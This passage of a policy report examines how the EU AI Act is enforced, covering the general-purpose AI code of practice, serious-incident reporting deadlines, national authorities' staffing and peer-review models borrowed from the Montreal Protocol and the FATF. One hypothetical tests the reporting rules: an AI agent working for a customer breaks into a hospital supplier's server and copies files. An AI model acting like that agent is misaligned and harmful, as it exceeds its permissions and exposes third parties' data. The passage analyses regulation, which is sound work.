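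Guidelines also tend to come late. The guidelines for general-purpose models came out 15 days before the duties they explain took effect. A year later, on 20 July 2026, the Commission published its guidelines on labelling AI-generated content, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). That left companies 13 days before the labelling duties took effect. By then, a company has normally settled on its own interpretation and may have built a product around it.

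### How experts drafted the code of practice

No harmonised standard exists yet for frontier models, so the main document for their developers is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Act required it by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it ten weeks late, on 10 July.

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, 13 of them according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The nine who led the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Over nine months the experts revised successive drafts after comments from developers, civil society and other specialists. They controlled the wording throughout, so this was a negotiation only in a loose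 sense, but they knew that a voluntary code would achieve little if the main developers refused to sign it.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 safety and security commitments, and the final version has ten. The experts drafting the code also left performance indicators out of the third draft and told readers not to expect them in the final text. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

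The final code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter supplies a standard form for documenting a model, and signatories promise to keep the documentation up to date, give the relevant information to those entitled to it and protect its quality and integrity, as AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out. The copyright chapter helps developers write the copyright policy that the Act requires.

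### What the safety and security chapter requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the official text, shows a process that starts well before a model goes on sale. The developer writes a framework, a document setting out how it will manage systemic risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. For each model it then works through the following steps:

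1. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of populations or decision-makers. The developer must also look for others.
2. **Test the model.** The tests must draw out what the model can really do, and at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. The testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and usually at least 20 business days. Independent outside evaluators must test it too, unless the developer searched early and found none, or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.
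3. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer defines measurable risk levels, adds a safety margin, and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.
4. **Report.** The AI Office must receive a full report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it trusts the developer's good faith and has an interim report. For a developer's most capable models, updates follow at least every six months unless little has changed.

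Signatories must also protect their models against theft. The chapter describes one kind of attacker in detail, a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

The two developers in the example could no longer study different risks, since weapons and manipulation are both on the compulsory list. They would also have trouble defending a test of only the public version. But each developer still sets its own limit under the chapter, so 20% and 40% are both possible if the developers can justify them. The AI Office can reject a justification, but the code sets no figure to compare a developer's limit with.

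Outside specialists also find parts of the code open to interpretation. When METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, turned the code into a sample framework, it had to add a note to one of the basic provisions on what a framework contains, beginning "We interpret this requirement to include".

### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced the first 26 signatories to its AI code of practice, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). An earlier edition of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28. By September 2026 the list had 21 names, as eight lesser-known ones no longer appeared and one had been added. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on both versions of the list. No Chinese developer is on either.

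Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code of practice and, in the words of MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), would "figure out its own way to comply". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It considered the code's transparency and copyright provisions harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). The Act still binds both companies. A developer that stays outside the code has to show compliance by other means, and the European Commission asks it to report them. This gives the AI Office more work, because it has to assess the developer's own method instead of checking the company against a text it already knows.

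Meta does not object to codes in general. PPC Land reports that Meta signed the separate code on labelling AI-generated content a year later, as did more than 180 organisations on the European Commission's first published list.

### The code's exact legal effect

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a developer rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Signing a code creates no new statutory duty, so a developer that breaks a commitment in it breaks the law only if it also breaches the Act. The Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The main rewards for signing are the ones the Commission says signatories get: less paperwork, more legal certainty and more trust.

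The 2026 amendments made the limits of this arrangement explicit. Article 56(6) used to let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal decision on which a committee of member states votes, and so give it "general validity" across the EU. The legislators removed that power. Under the new wording the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment. Recital 41 explains that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so formal approval was not strictly necessary. (The recital cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, as a basis for relying on codes. The legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2).)

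The missing presumption matters most in a dispute. A developer that has followed the code has a recognised argument that it complied, and the Commission would look inconsistent if it punished conduct it had already called adequate. But the AI Office could still find that a particular test was too weak or a limit too generous. It was never clear what "general validity" would have meant for a company that refused to sign, and since the amendment the question no longer matters in practice. The Commission keeps a separate power, in Article 56(9), to impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate, which gives developers some reason to keep the code adequate.

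### One duty from the article to the form

Serious-incident reporting is among the most precise duties in the code. It is based on Article 55(1)(c), which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes in full. Developers must report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The article does not specify which information is relevant, what counts as undue delay or which national authorities to notify.

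The Commission's guidelines help mainly with an earlier question, namely whose models carry the duty. The accompanying instructions tell developers how to submit a report. The detail is in the ninth commitment of the code, which lists nine items of information and sets deadlines for the first report:

| If the model led, directly or indirectly, to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
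| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Unresolved incidents need an update every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The Commission later issued a template based on this commitment. act legal noticed that the template has no field for stating whether a report is the first, an interim one or the last, which is awkward because the scheme requires reports at each of those stages.

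Even so, two honest readers could disagree about a fairly ordinary case. Suppose an AI agent working for a customer breaks into a hospital supplier's server and copies some files before engineers stop it. Nobody is hurt and the server keeps running. One reader sees a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. The other relies on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the Act. It covers deaths and serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not list cybersecurity breaches separately, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. On this reading the event may be only a "near miss", which the code treats as background data. If the files contained patients' details, the first reader could reply that copying them infringed data-protection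 law, which protects a fundamental right. But that argument would bring the case under the 15-day limit as well as the five-day one.

The readers could also disagree about when the deadlines start. They run from when the developer becomes "aware of the involvement" of its model, yet they also apply where it only suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood". Suppose a developer finds signs of its model's involvement in logs on a Thursday, and its engineers confirm it the following Wednesday. The five-day limit ends on the Tuesday before the confirmation if it starts with suspicion, or on the Monday after if it starts with confirmation. The start date is even less certain for agents that operate unsupervised for long periods.

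The texts also don't settle which national authority should receive the report. The new Article 75(1a) is clearer for high-risk AI systems that the AI Office itself supervises, because the AI Office passes the information to the authority where the provider or its legal representative is based. For models, the authorities in the victim's country and the developer's country might each assume that the other has received the report. The AI Office could remove much of this doubt by publishing a dozen worked examples. Tests on sample cases, discussed in a later section, would then show whether national authorities interpret the examples the same way.

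### Precise rules against principles

The incident deadlines are rules, while the requirement to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" is a principle. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches for frontier AI. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour would serve its aim, but they cost more to enforce. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum and advises governments to start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, urgently build expertise, and move towards rules over time.

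Their advice depends on seven assumptions, including that the risks change quickly, that developers are best placed to invent safety measures but have incentives that conflict with the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's methods than at prescribing them. They concede that relying more on rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

Anderljung became a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter, which largely follows this pattern. It sets exact requirements for paperwork, deadlines and ordinary computer security, including the strength of encryption for a model in transit. It uses vaguer terms, such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", for questions that science has not settled.

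Later experience supports the warning that rules go out of date. The Act's most precise rule on models is the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or add criteria based on capabilities.

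The second part of the advice, close oversight, fared worse. The AI Office had no enforcement powers in the first year and has not reported evaluating any models since, so nobody can yet tell how well it judges developers' methods. Without such evaluation, regulating by principles comes close to letting developers regulate themselves.

Uniformity is another reason to prefer detailed rules to vague principles. If the AI Office alone applies a vague principle, it can treat two companies inconsistently, but the same officials can notice and correct the mistake. When 27 national authorities apply one to products such as the application sorter, each has to make its own judgement and may never see the others'. So it makes sense to give national authorities more detailed rules than the AI Office needs, and to do so earlier, even if some of the detail later proves wrong.

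### Whether negotiated codes drift towards existing practice

Critics of negotiated codes expect them to drift towards what companies already do. Developers know more than officials about their own methods and can threaten not to sign, so the drafters may settle for describing current practice. The EU code offers some evidence for this. Its glossary defines "best practice" as whatever developers of frontier models accept as best. Signatories choose their own risk limits, and the drafters dropped performance indicators. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen recommended the code to companies as "Co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

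The chapter also lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a new model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". Any model on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can qualify as one, provided the developer knows it well enough and there is no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. This was a real concession in 2025, but it matters less each year because new frontier models are soon much more capable than those older ones.

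In the drafters' defence, the code requires frameworks and evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which the same glossary defines as going beyond best practice. If one developer invents a better test, the others should in time have to match it. Starting from existing practice is also sensible when only the developers know how to test these models. A code that made the practices of the most careful developers the minimum for all would raise standards among the rest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the chapter as such a minimum.

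Meta's refusal to sign the code and xAI's refusal to sign two of its chapters count against the critics' claim that the code only described what companies were already doing. If that were true, Meta would have given up little by signing, and xAI would have had no reason to leave out the two chapters. But the refusals are weak evidence about safety. xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security, and it might have found that chapter sensible or just easy to comply with.

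The objection seems right about risk limits, which each company still sets for itself, but much less convincing about testing and reporting. The AI Office could learn more than its critics can, because it receives the unredacted frameworks and reports. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep their application of the code consistent, though a forum of the companies concerned could just as easily spread the most convenient interpretation. If the limits in successive frameworks loosen as models become more capable, or cluster around the most lenient developer's, the code is weakening in practice. The new Article 56(6) already requires the Commission and the AI Board to monitor whether the code meets its objectives, and they could begin by publishing the range of limits without naming the companies. The AI Office can then raise the outliers in its talks with individual developers.

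## Building and sharing expertise among national authorities

Clear guidance does not help an authority that has nobody to apply it. An official who receives a complaint about the application sorter needs the legal power to demand its documents, enough time to read them, the skill to test the product and a computer to run the test on. The official must also be able to continue the investigation if the company is a large local employer and a minister applies pressure.

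### What an authority needs and how to check it

Article 70 of the AI Act makes governments responsible for most of this work. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, national authorities must be independent and impartial, and must have adequate money, staff, technical resources and infrastructure. Their staff must be permanently available and must collectively understand AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. Governments must review these needs every year.

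Governments also had to report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff by 2 August 2025, and must do so again every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, which may make recommendations. But the Act sets no minimum number of staff, so a government with three inspectors can report that it has enough. The Act also doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, and few figures are public. The central regulator therefore needs evidence beyond what governments report.

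| Part of capacity | What can look good on paper | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A minister has announced which body will do the job | Whether a law in force lets that body demand documents, enter premises and impose fines |
| Staff | An existing agency reports its whole workforce | How many hours its people spend on AI files |
| Technical skill | Degrees and course certificates | Whether staff can find faults that an outside expert has planted in a sample product |
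| Equipment | A budget line for computing | Whether staff can run a test this month, and on whose machines |
| Independence | A clause in the statute | Who appoints and dismisses the head, who sets the budget, and which files ministers have asked about |

Total headcounts are especially misleading because most countries are giving AI work to agencies that already have other jobs. Ireland's data protection authority grew from 213 people in early 2024 to 251, according to Euronews (2025). It also received 11,091 new cases, about 44 for each member of staff. We can infer almost nothing from its growth about how many people could examine a hiring tool.

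The number of agencies matters too. Cyprus gave the whole job to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. The Dutch draft law would use ten, and a Latvian government report suggests 12 to 14. Dividing the work keeps medical AI with people who understand medicine, but it can leave each agency with few technical specialists. If a small country can afford 12 AI specialists and places one in each of 12 agencies, one resignation leaves an agency with none. Latvia could avoid this by keeping its specialists in one team that all the agencies can call on.

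Hungary's market surveillance authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development. Ireland's single point of contact has been the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, although the government planned to hand that role to a new national AI office by August 2026. A minister responsible for attracting companies has an obvious conflict of interest when one of them breaks the rules. The conflict is much more serious in Hungary, where the minister also supervises the market.

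### Fifteen months of missing authorities

Governments also had to choose a single point of contact from among their authorities by August 2025. That office is the only channel between a country's authorities and the Commission, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* explains for Germany. Counts since then measure different things.

| Date | Who counted | Result for the 27 member states |
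|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Marcelin, from the Commission's list | 8 contact points |
| April 2026 | European Commission | 8 contact points, 3 of them provisional |
| 17 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 9 countries had named both types of authority, 12 had partly done so or had plans, 6 had named none |
| 9 November 2026 | European Commission, through the press | 11 finished, 10 provisional, 6 with no authority |

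The November count comes from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper report that draws on Politico. The six countries with no authority were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia. Another ten had chosen an authority, but the choice still needed formal approval. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the latecomers.

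These lists are not fully reliable. In April the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* had no entry for Denmark or Finland, although the Danish law had been in force since 2 August 2025 and the Finnish one since 1 January 2026. The Future of Life Institute counts Hungary as finished because it appointed its authorities by government decree, yet the Commission listed it among the six countries with none. A national law alone is not enough, because a government must also notify the Commission of its authorities and their tasks, according to the European Commission's *Article 70*. Perhaps Hungary never notified the Commission properly, or the Commission found something wrong with the decree.

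Lack of money does not explain why some countries were late to designate their authorities. In June the countries that had finished included Cyprus, Lithuania and Malta, while France, Germany and the Netherlands had not. Austria and Belgium still had no authority in November. Naming an authority takes little money, but giving it powers usually requires legislation, which can stall for reasons unrelated to AI. The German bill cleared the cabinet in February 2026 but still needed to pass both chambers of parliament in June. Spain set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023, well before the deadline, but the Commission still listed its designation as provisional in April 2026.

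Governments' compliance with another of the Act's requirements supports this explanation. They had to identify the bodies that protect fundamental rights and may demand documents about high-risk systems, and all 27 had done so by June 2026. Most of these bodies already existed, and the Act itself gives them this new right, so governments only had to submit their names.

### How late countries delayed everyone

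The Commission could not wait for the latecomers, because the duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In recital 40 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council cite "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities" among their reasons for postponing the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. They add in recital 2 that the late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome for companies than expected.

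Legislators had a good reason to postpone the duties for every country, including those that were ready. If the rules for the application sorter had started only in countries with an authority, its maker would have had duties in Denmark but not in Austria, and the Act is meant to prevent such unevenness. But a Danish job applicant now waits 16 months longer for protection, although Denmark met its deadline. Austria lost nothing by being late, so governments may feel less pressure to meet the next deadline.

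The delay in setting up national authorities was probably not the decisive cause. The same recital lists late technical standards first, and without standards even a well-staffed authority would have had trouble judging products consistently. Certification did not strictly require an authority in every country either, since a company can normally use a certifier based in another member state. Supervision was harder to replace, because a country without an authority has nobody to take a product off its market, and the AI Office has no general power to step in.

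The new dates give the late countries time to hire as well as to legislate. An authority that gets its powers in mid-2027 and then needs nine months to recruit testers will miss the December start. The AI Office should therefore ask each government now when it will have its law in place and when its first testers will start work.

### The AI Office's own staff

The AI Office needs its own specialists before it can lend any to national authorities. Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. The two figures may come from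 different dates, or one may exclude people without technical jobs.

The Commission has advertised about 40 more posts, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A Council of the EU working paper records that the Commission also told member states the AI Office would need 53 extra full-time posts for its new mandate over AI systems. The two figures may overlap. The advertised posts are contract positions, but recital 29 of the amending regulation calls for enough "permanent personnel" with deep technical expertise. An evaluator who leaves when a contract ends takes unrecorded knowledge with them, such as which developer's test results have needed a second look.

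Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, which is more than the entire AI Office has today. Christoph cites the number without giving the calculation behind it, but a rough calculation with invented workloads shows what such a number depends on. Suppose that 15 developers, the most that the drafters of the code of practice had in mind, each release two models a year, and that four specialists need ten weeks to evaluate each model. That makes 1,200 person-weeks, or about 27 full-time people if each works 44 weeks a year. Doubling the number of specialists per model would raise the total to 55 people. If 200 models cross the systemic-risk threshold, as the drafters feared might happen, evaluating them with four specialists per model would take about 180 people. These totals exclude lawyers and staff to read incident reports.

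By this estimate, a target of 160 staff is reasonable if the number of frontier models stays small, but too low if the number grows and the Commission keeps the current threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce the staff needed by more than recruitment is likely to add.

Pay is only part of the difficulty in hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in 2025, found salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's job advertisements, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Office faces pressure to balance nationalities. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty when the article was published. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has since taken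 it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to Transformer. It can also pay more than ordinary civil-service rates. Because it cannot fine developers or order models off the market, it spends little effort on legal cases and can concentrate on testing. The AI Office has stronger powers but, at least at the start, had fewer resources for using them. The AI Office has also received help from outside its main budget, including a €9 million project to strengthen its evaluation of models, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*.

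Higher pay would help the AI Office more than any other single change, but some specialists accept less money for this work. The Office has hired one from Google and another from the UK institute. A national authority in a small country will find such people harder to attract, since it offers neither Brussels tax treatment nor regular access to frontier models. Central hiring could make its position worse if the AI Office recruits the few specialists that national authorities have.

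### Six ways to share expertise

Borrowing experts makes it cheaper for an authority to take on a case, but it also gives the authority's government a reason not to hire its own. The table compares six options. Its entries on cost and speed are judgements, because the Act's record is too short to draw figures from.

| Option | Cost to the centre | Speed | Risk that countries stop investing |
|---|---|---|---|
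| Grants for national posts | High | A year or more | High, unless the country must add its own money |
| Training | Low | Months | Low |
| Seconded staff | Medium | Weeks to months | High if the loan has no end date |
| Shared expert panel | Low to medium | Weeks, once the panel is running | Medium, lower if users pay |
| Common testing facilities | High at first, then low per test | Two years or more | Medium |
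| Lead authorities that specialise | Low | Months to agree, longer to build up | High for the areas a country gives up |

Grants are the most direct way to help an underfunded national authority, but also the easiest for a government to misuse. A government that planned to hire six testers and receives money for four can pay for only two itself and spend the savings elsewhere, so the authority still has six. The central regulator can prevent this by funding only posts above the existing number and reducing its share each year until the country pays for all of them.

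Training costs little, but a two-week course will not teach a product inspector to test a language model. Officials learn more by working on real products. The sandboxes that Ahern examines could give them this experience, since the World Bank has found that such schemes may improve regulators' ability to judge the risks of new technology. Sandboxes take a lot of staff time, however, and help only a few companies directly. The countries that most need the practice may also be the least able to run one. Ahern notes that limited expertise and resources may be among the reasons some EU countries never set up sandboxes for financial technology.

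Seconding staff, meaning lending officials from one authority to another, is the quickest way to help with a stalled case. Each loan should require the host to name a permanent employee who will work beside the visitor and take over by a fixed date. Otherwise, the host may rely on the loan instead of recruiting. An authority that keeps losing its best people to its neighbours will stop lending them. With secondments to the AI Office, the risk is that national officials learn a great deal there and do not return to their own authorities.

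The shared scientific panel already exists and has held its first meeting, according to Politis. Countries that call on its experts may have to pay fees. Recital 30 of the amending regulation sets these at the rate the Commission pays, which simplifies the original arrangement. A fee discourages governments from using the panel as free labour, but it burdens the poorest authorities most. The AI Office could waive it for an authority's first few requests. The panel's sixty members, who must also serve the AI Office, cannot do the routine testing for 27 countries, whatever the fee. They are better suited to questions that many authorities share, such as whether a common method of measuring bias in hiring tools is sound.

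Shared testing facilities make sense for equipment that few countries would use every week. Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate at least one testing support structure for AI, which can test products for national authorities, develop methods and give technical advice. A shared laboratory would also make results more comparable, since products sent by different authorities would go through the same procedure. But national officials must still choose what to test, understand the result and defend it in court, where an authority that relies on reports it doesn't understand is likely to lose to a company with good experts.

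Appointing lead authorities would save the most staff. The Dutch could lead on hiring tools, for example, and the Finns on energy systems. The Act's main list of high-risk uses has eight areas, from education to border control. If all 27 countries employed one specialist for each area, they would need 216 people. If eight countries each kept a team of five for a different area and every country had two generalists, the total would be 94.

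However, the Act does not provide for such a division of labour. A lead authority could advise the others and join their investigations, but each would still make its own decisions. A specialist team might also become too close to the companies it sees most often, or treat a local one leniently, and the other authorities would then lack the knowledge to notice. So the lead in each area should preferably go to a country without a dominant company in that area, and a second country should keep a smaller team.

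Training and shared testing facilities are the safest places to start, because they do little to discourage governments from hiring their own staff. Secondments and grants can help the weakest authorities more, but only if they come with conditions that the central regulator is prepared to enforce.

### Aid with deadlines: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known attempt to pair aid with deadlines. Many of its poorer members could not report their use of ozone-destroying chemicals without help. In 1990 its members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, with up to $240 million for the first three years, and it has since approved more than $4 billion. Industrialised countries pay into the Fund, which covers the extra costs that developing countries face in giving up the chemicals. Part of the money supports permanent ozone offices in developing countries' governments.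 These offices collect data, license imports and help train customs officers.

The funding came with deadlines. Developing countries had ten years longer than other countries, but they had to freeze their use of CFCs, the best-known of the chemicals, in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. A country that expected to miss a target could report itself. A committee of ten member states then reviewed the case and recommended a response to the full meeting of the parties, which could offer help, issue a caution or suspend privileges under the treaty, including access to funding.

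Russia was the hardest early test. In 1995 it announced that it would miss the January 1996 deadline for industrialised countries. The other parties tied international aid to its progress and reporting, and limited its exports of the chemicals. The aid came from the Global Environment Facility rather than the fund for developing countries, because Russia did not count as one. Russia ended CFC production in 2000, nearly five years late.

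By 2010 developing countries had reported an almost complete end to their use of CFCs. It is hard to say how much of this the Fund achieved, because substitutes became available and cheaper in the same years, and some manufacturers had their own reasons to sell them. The ozone offices are more useful evidence for a central regulator, because many governments would have had little reason to set one up without outside money. But after 2012, scientists measuring the atmosphere detected new emissions of CFC-11 that were absent from the official reports. They traced a large part of these emissions to eastern China, although the Fund had paid China to close its CFC plants.

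A comparable bargain for AI would pay part of the salaries of permanent national testers for a few years, in return for a recruitment plan with deadlines. The AI Office would stop the payments if the posts stayed empty, and would check the authority's work on actual products instead of relying on its annual report. It would also give extra time to individual authorities that had a plan, whereas the Digital Omnibus gave extra time to the whole EU. In the meantime, someone else would have to check the products sold in those authorities' countries.

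The treaty's members directed the money to countries that could not afford to comply. Some of the six governments without an AI authority in November 2026 might fit that description, but Austria and Belgium hardly do, so a grant would help them little. They need a deadline with a consequence for missing it, and under the AI Act the Commission has to go to court to get one.

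## Peer exchange, peer review and tests of consistency

National authorities often learn more from their counterparts abroad than from the central regulator. A Finnish inspector who has tested hiring tools can quickly tell whether a Dutch file on software that sorts job applications is sound, and the Dutch may take criticism better from her than from Brussels. But she may be lenient, because a Dutch inspector could review her files next year.

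Some forms of cooperation between authorities reveal much more about their work than others. In an exchange of experience, a Dutch official might explain at a meeting how her office tests hiring tools, but her colleagues hear only what she chooses to tell them. In joint work on a case, Dutch and Danish officials test one of these tools together and share the results, though each authority still makes its own decision. In a formal review, officials from other countries read a sample of the Dutch authority's files, interview its staff and report on how well it does its job. A formal review is the most likely to uncover neglected files, since nobody presents those at a meeting or proposes a joint investigation of them.

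### What the AI Board has done so far

The AI Act provides mainly for peer exchange between national authorities. Article 70(7) requires the Commission to facilitate it, and Article 66 lets the AI Board share expertise, help align administrative practice and assess what training national staff need. The Board must have two standing sub-groups, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities.

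Joint investigations have a narrow legal basis. Article 74(11), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, allows a national authority or the Commission to propose one for "specific categories of high-risk AI systems" that present a serious risk in at least two member states. The AI Office coordinates the work, and the Board may support it if the authorities concerned agree. The scientific panel can also help, since its remit covers cross-border market surveillance, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). But Article 74(11) gives a joint team no power to order anything, so each authority has to act on the findings itself. There is also little to investigate until the main high-risk duties start.

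By late November 2026 the Board had met ten times. The minutes of its third meeting, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), show that members already knew where they were likely to diverge. They reported trouble finding technical experts and wanted a more coordinated approach to penalties, and several stressed the need to interpret the Act uniformly. The minutes do not attribute these remarks to countries. Members agreed at that meeting that anyone who wants a position on record must say so explicitly. This may make officials more candid, but outsiders cannot tell which government is struggling.

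The two standing sub-groups came later. A July 2025 letter from the European Commission, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025), asked governments to name their representatives by mid-September and advised countries without an authority to nominate someone provisionally from the body they expected to choose. Only authorities and the Commission may attend the market surveillance group, so inspectors can talk there without companies listening. For the transparency sub-group, Sioli (2025), in *Member States nominations for AI Board sub group on transparency*, asked instead for experts from government ministries, who may know the law well but will not usually handle complaints.

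Since then the Board's members have exchanged a good deal of information. The Board compared good practice on sandboxes in March 2026 and endorsed three sub-group reports, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). Ahern had urged the Commission and the Board to coordinate national sandboxes without centralising them, because each could otherwise give companies different answers about the same rule. The Board has endorsed a document that answers common questions about how the AI Act and the EU's medical device laws interact. In September members discussed lending market surveillance staff to the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). In November governments described their experience with sandboxes, appointing market surveillance authorities and the bans on certain AI practices.

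The Commission's accounts of the March and November meetings report no joint investigation and no review of a national authority, which is understandable while several countries still have no authority to review. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the Board will now elect its chair for two years. Until now the chair has come from the country holding the presidency of the Council of the EU, which changes every six months, so the new term could make a longer programme easier to run.

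The Board could start peer reviews without new legislation. The AI Act applies the EU's general law on product checks, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to AI systems, and Article 12 of that regulation provides for voluntary peer reviews of market surveillance authorities. The results go to a network of product authorities, and nobody is required to publish them. Because participation is voluntary, an authority that has shelved cases involving local companies is unlikely to take part.

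### A peer review step by step

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) runs the most elaborate peer-review system that a central AI regulator could copy. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. No treaty makes its 40 "Recommendations" binding, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them and accept reviews by the FATF or one of its regional counterparts.

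| Step | What the FATF does | What a review of an AI authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| Common questions | Applies the same 40 Recommendations and 11 tests of effectiveness to every country | Ask every authority about its powers, testers and handling of files |
| Self-assessment | Has the country describe its laws and supply figures and cases | Have the authority list all its files, with their age and the company's home country |
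| Visit | Sends experts from other countries to question officials, police and banks, usually for about two weeks | Send inspectors who pick files at random and repeat one product test |
| Draft findings | Has the experts propose a rating on each point | Have the inspectors say which files they would have handled differently |
| Reply | Lets the country comment, and defend itself before the other members | Give the authority a month to correct errors and explain its choices |
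| Publication | Publishes the report and ratings | Publish the findings and the reply, without business secrets |
| Follow-up | Requires progress reports, with closer monitoring for poor performers | Agree dates for each repair and return after a year |

The AI Office should copy the FATF's practice of giving each country two ratings. "Technical compliance" covers the laws and powers a country has, and "effectiveness" covers what it achieves with them. A government with an excellent statute and no prosecutions scores well on the first and badly on the second. Under the AI Act, the two ratings would show which countries have appointed an authority that is inactive.

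Reviews can also identify who needs technical help, but they take a lot of staff time. An FATF evaluation takes well over a year from preparation to publication. Reviewing 27 countries every five years would mean five or six reviews a year. If each review occupied four foreign officials for six weeks, including reading and writing, the authorities would together contribute about 130 person-weeks a year, or roughly the work of three full-time inspectors. The EU as a whole could manage that, but a country with only two inspectors would struggle to spare one, so smaller authorities could send someone less often.

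### How a country enters and leaves the FATF's list

The FATF's main sanction is the "grey list", officially the list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. It does not impose fines. In the round of reviews that began in 2014, a country could be considered for listing if it met fixed criteria for poor performance, such as failing at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations. It then normally had a year to improve. If it had not made enough progress, its government had to make a high-level political commitment to an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF put the country on the list. A separate "black list" is for the worst cases, such as North Korea, and the FATF calls on its members to protect themselves against the countries on it.

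South Africa went through the whole process. A report published in October 2021 found it weak on 20 of the 40 Recommendations and on all 11 tests of effectiveness. The country passed new laws, but the FATF listed it in February 2023 with 22 tasks to complete. In June 2025 the FATF judged that South Africa had substantially completed them. A team then visited to check that the reforms were working and likely to last, and the FATF removed the country from the list in October 2025, after 32 months.

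A listed government therefore knows what it has to do, and it cannot get off the list by promising to do it. The visit before removal is especially useful because a country near the end of its plan has a strong incentive to overstate its progress.

### Whether listing changes behaviour

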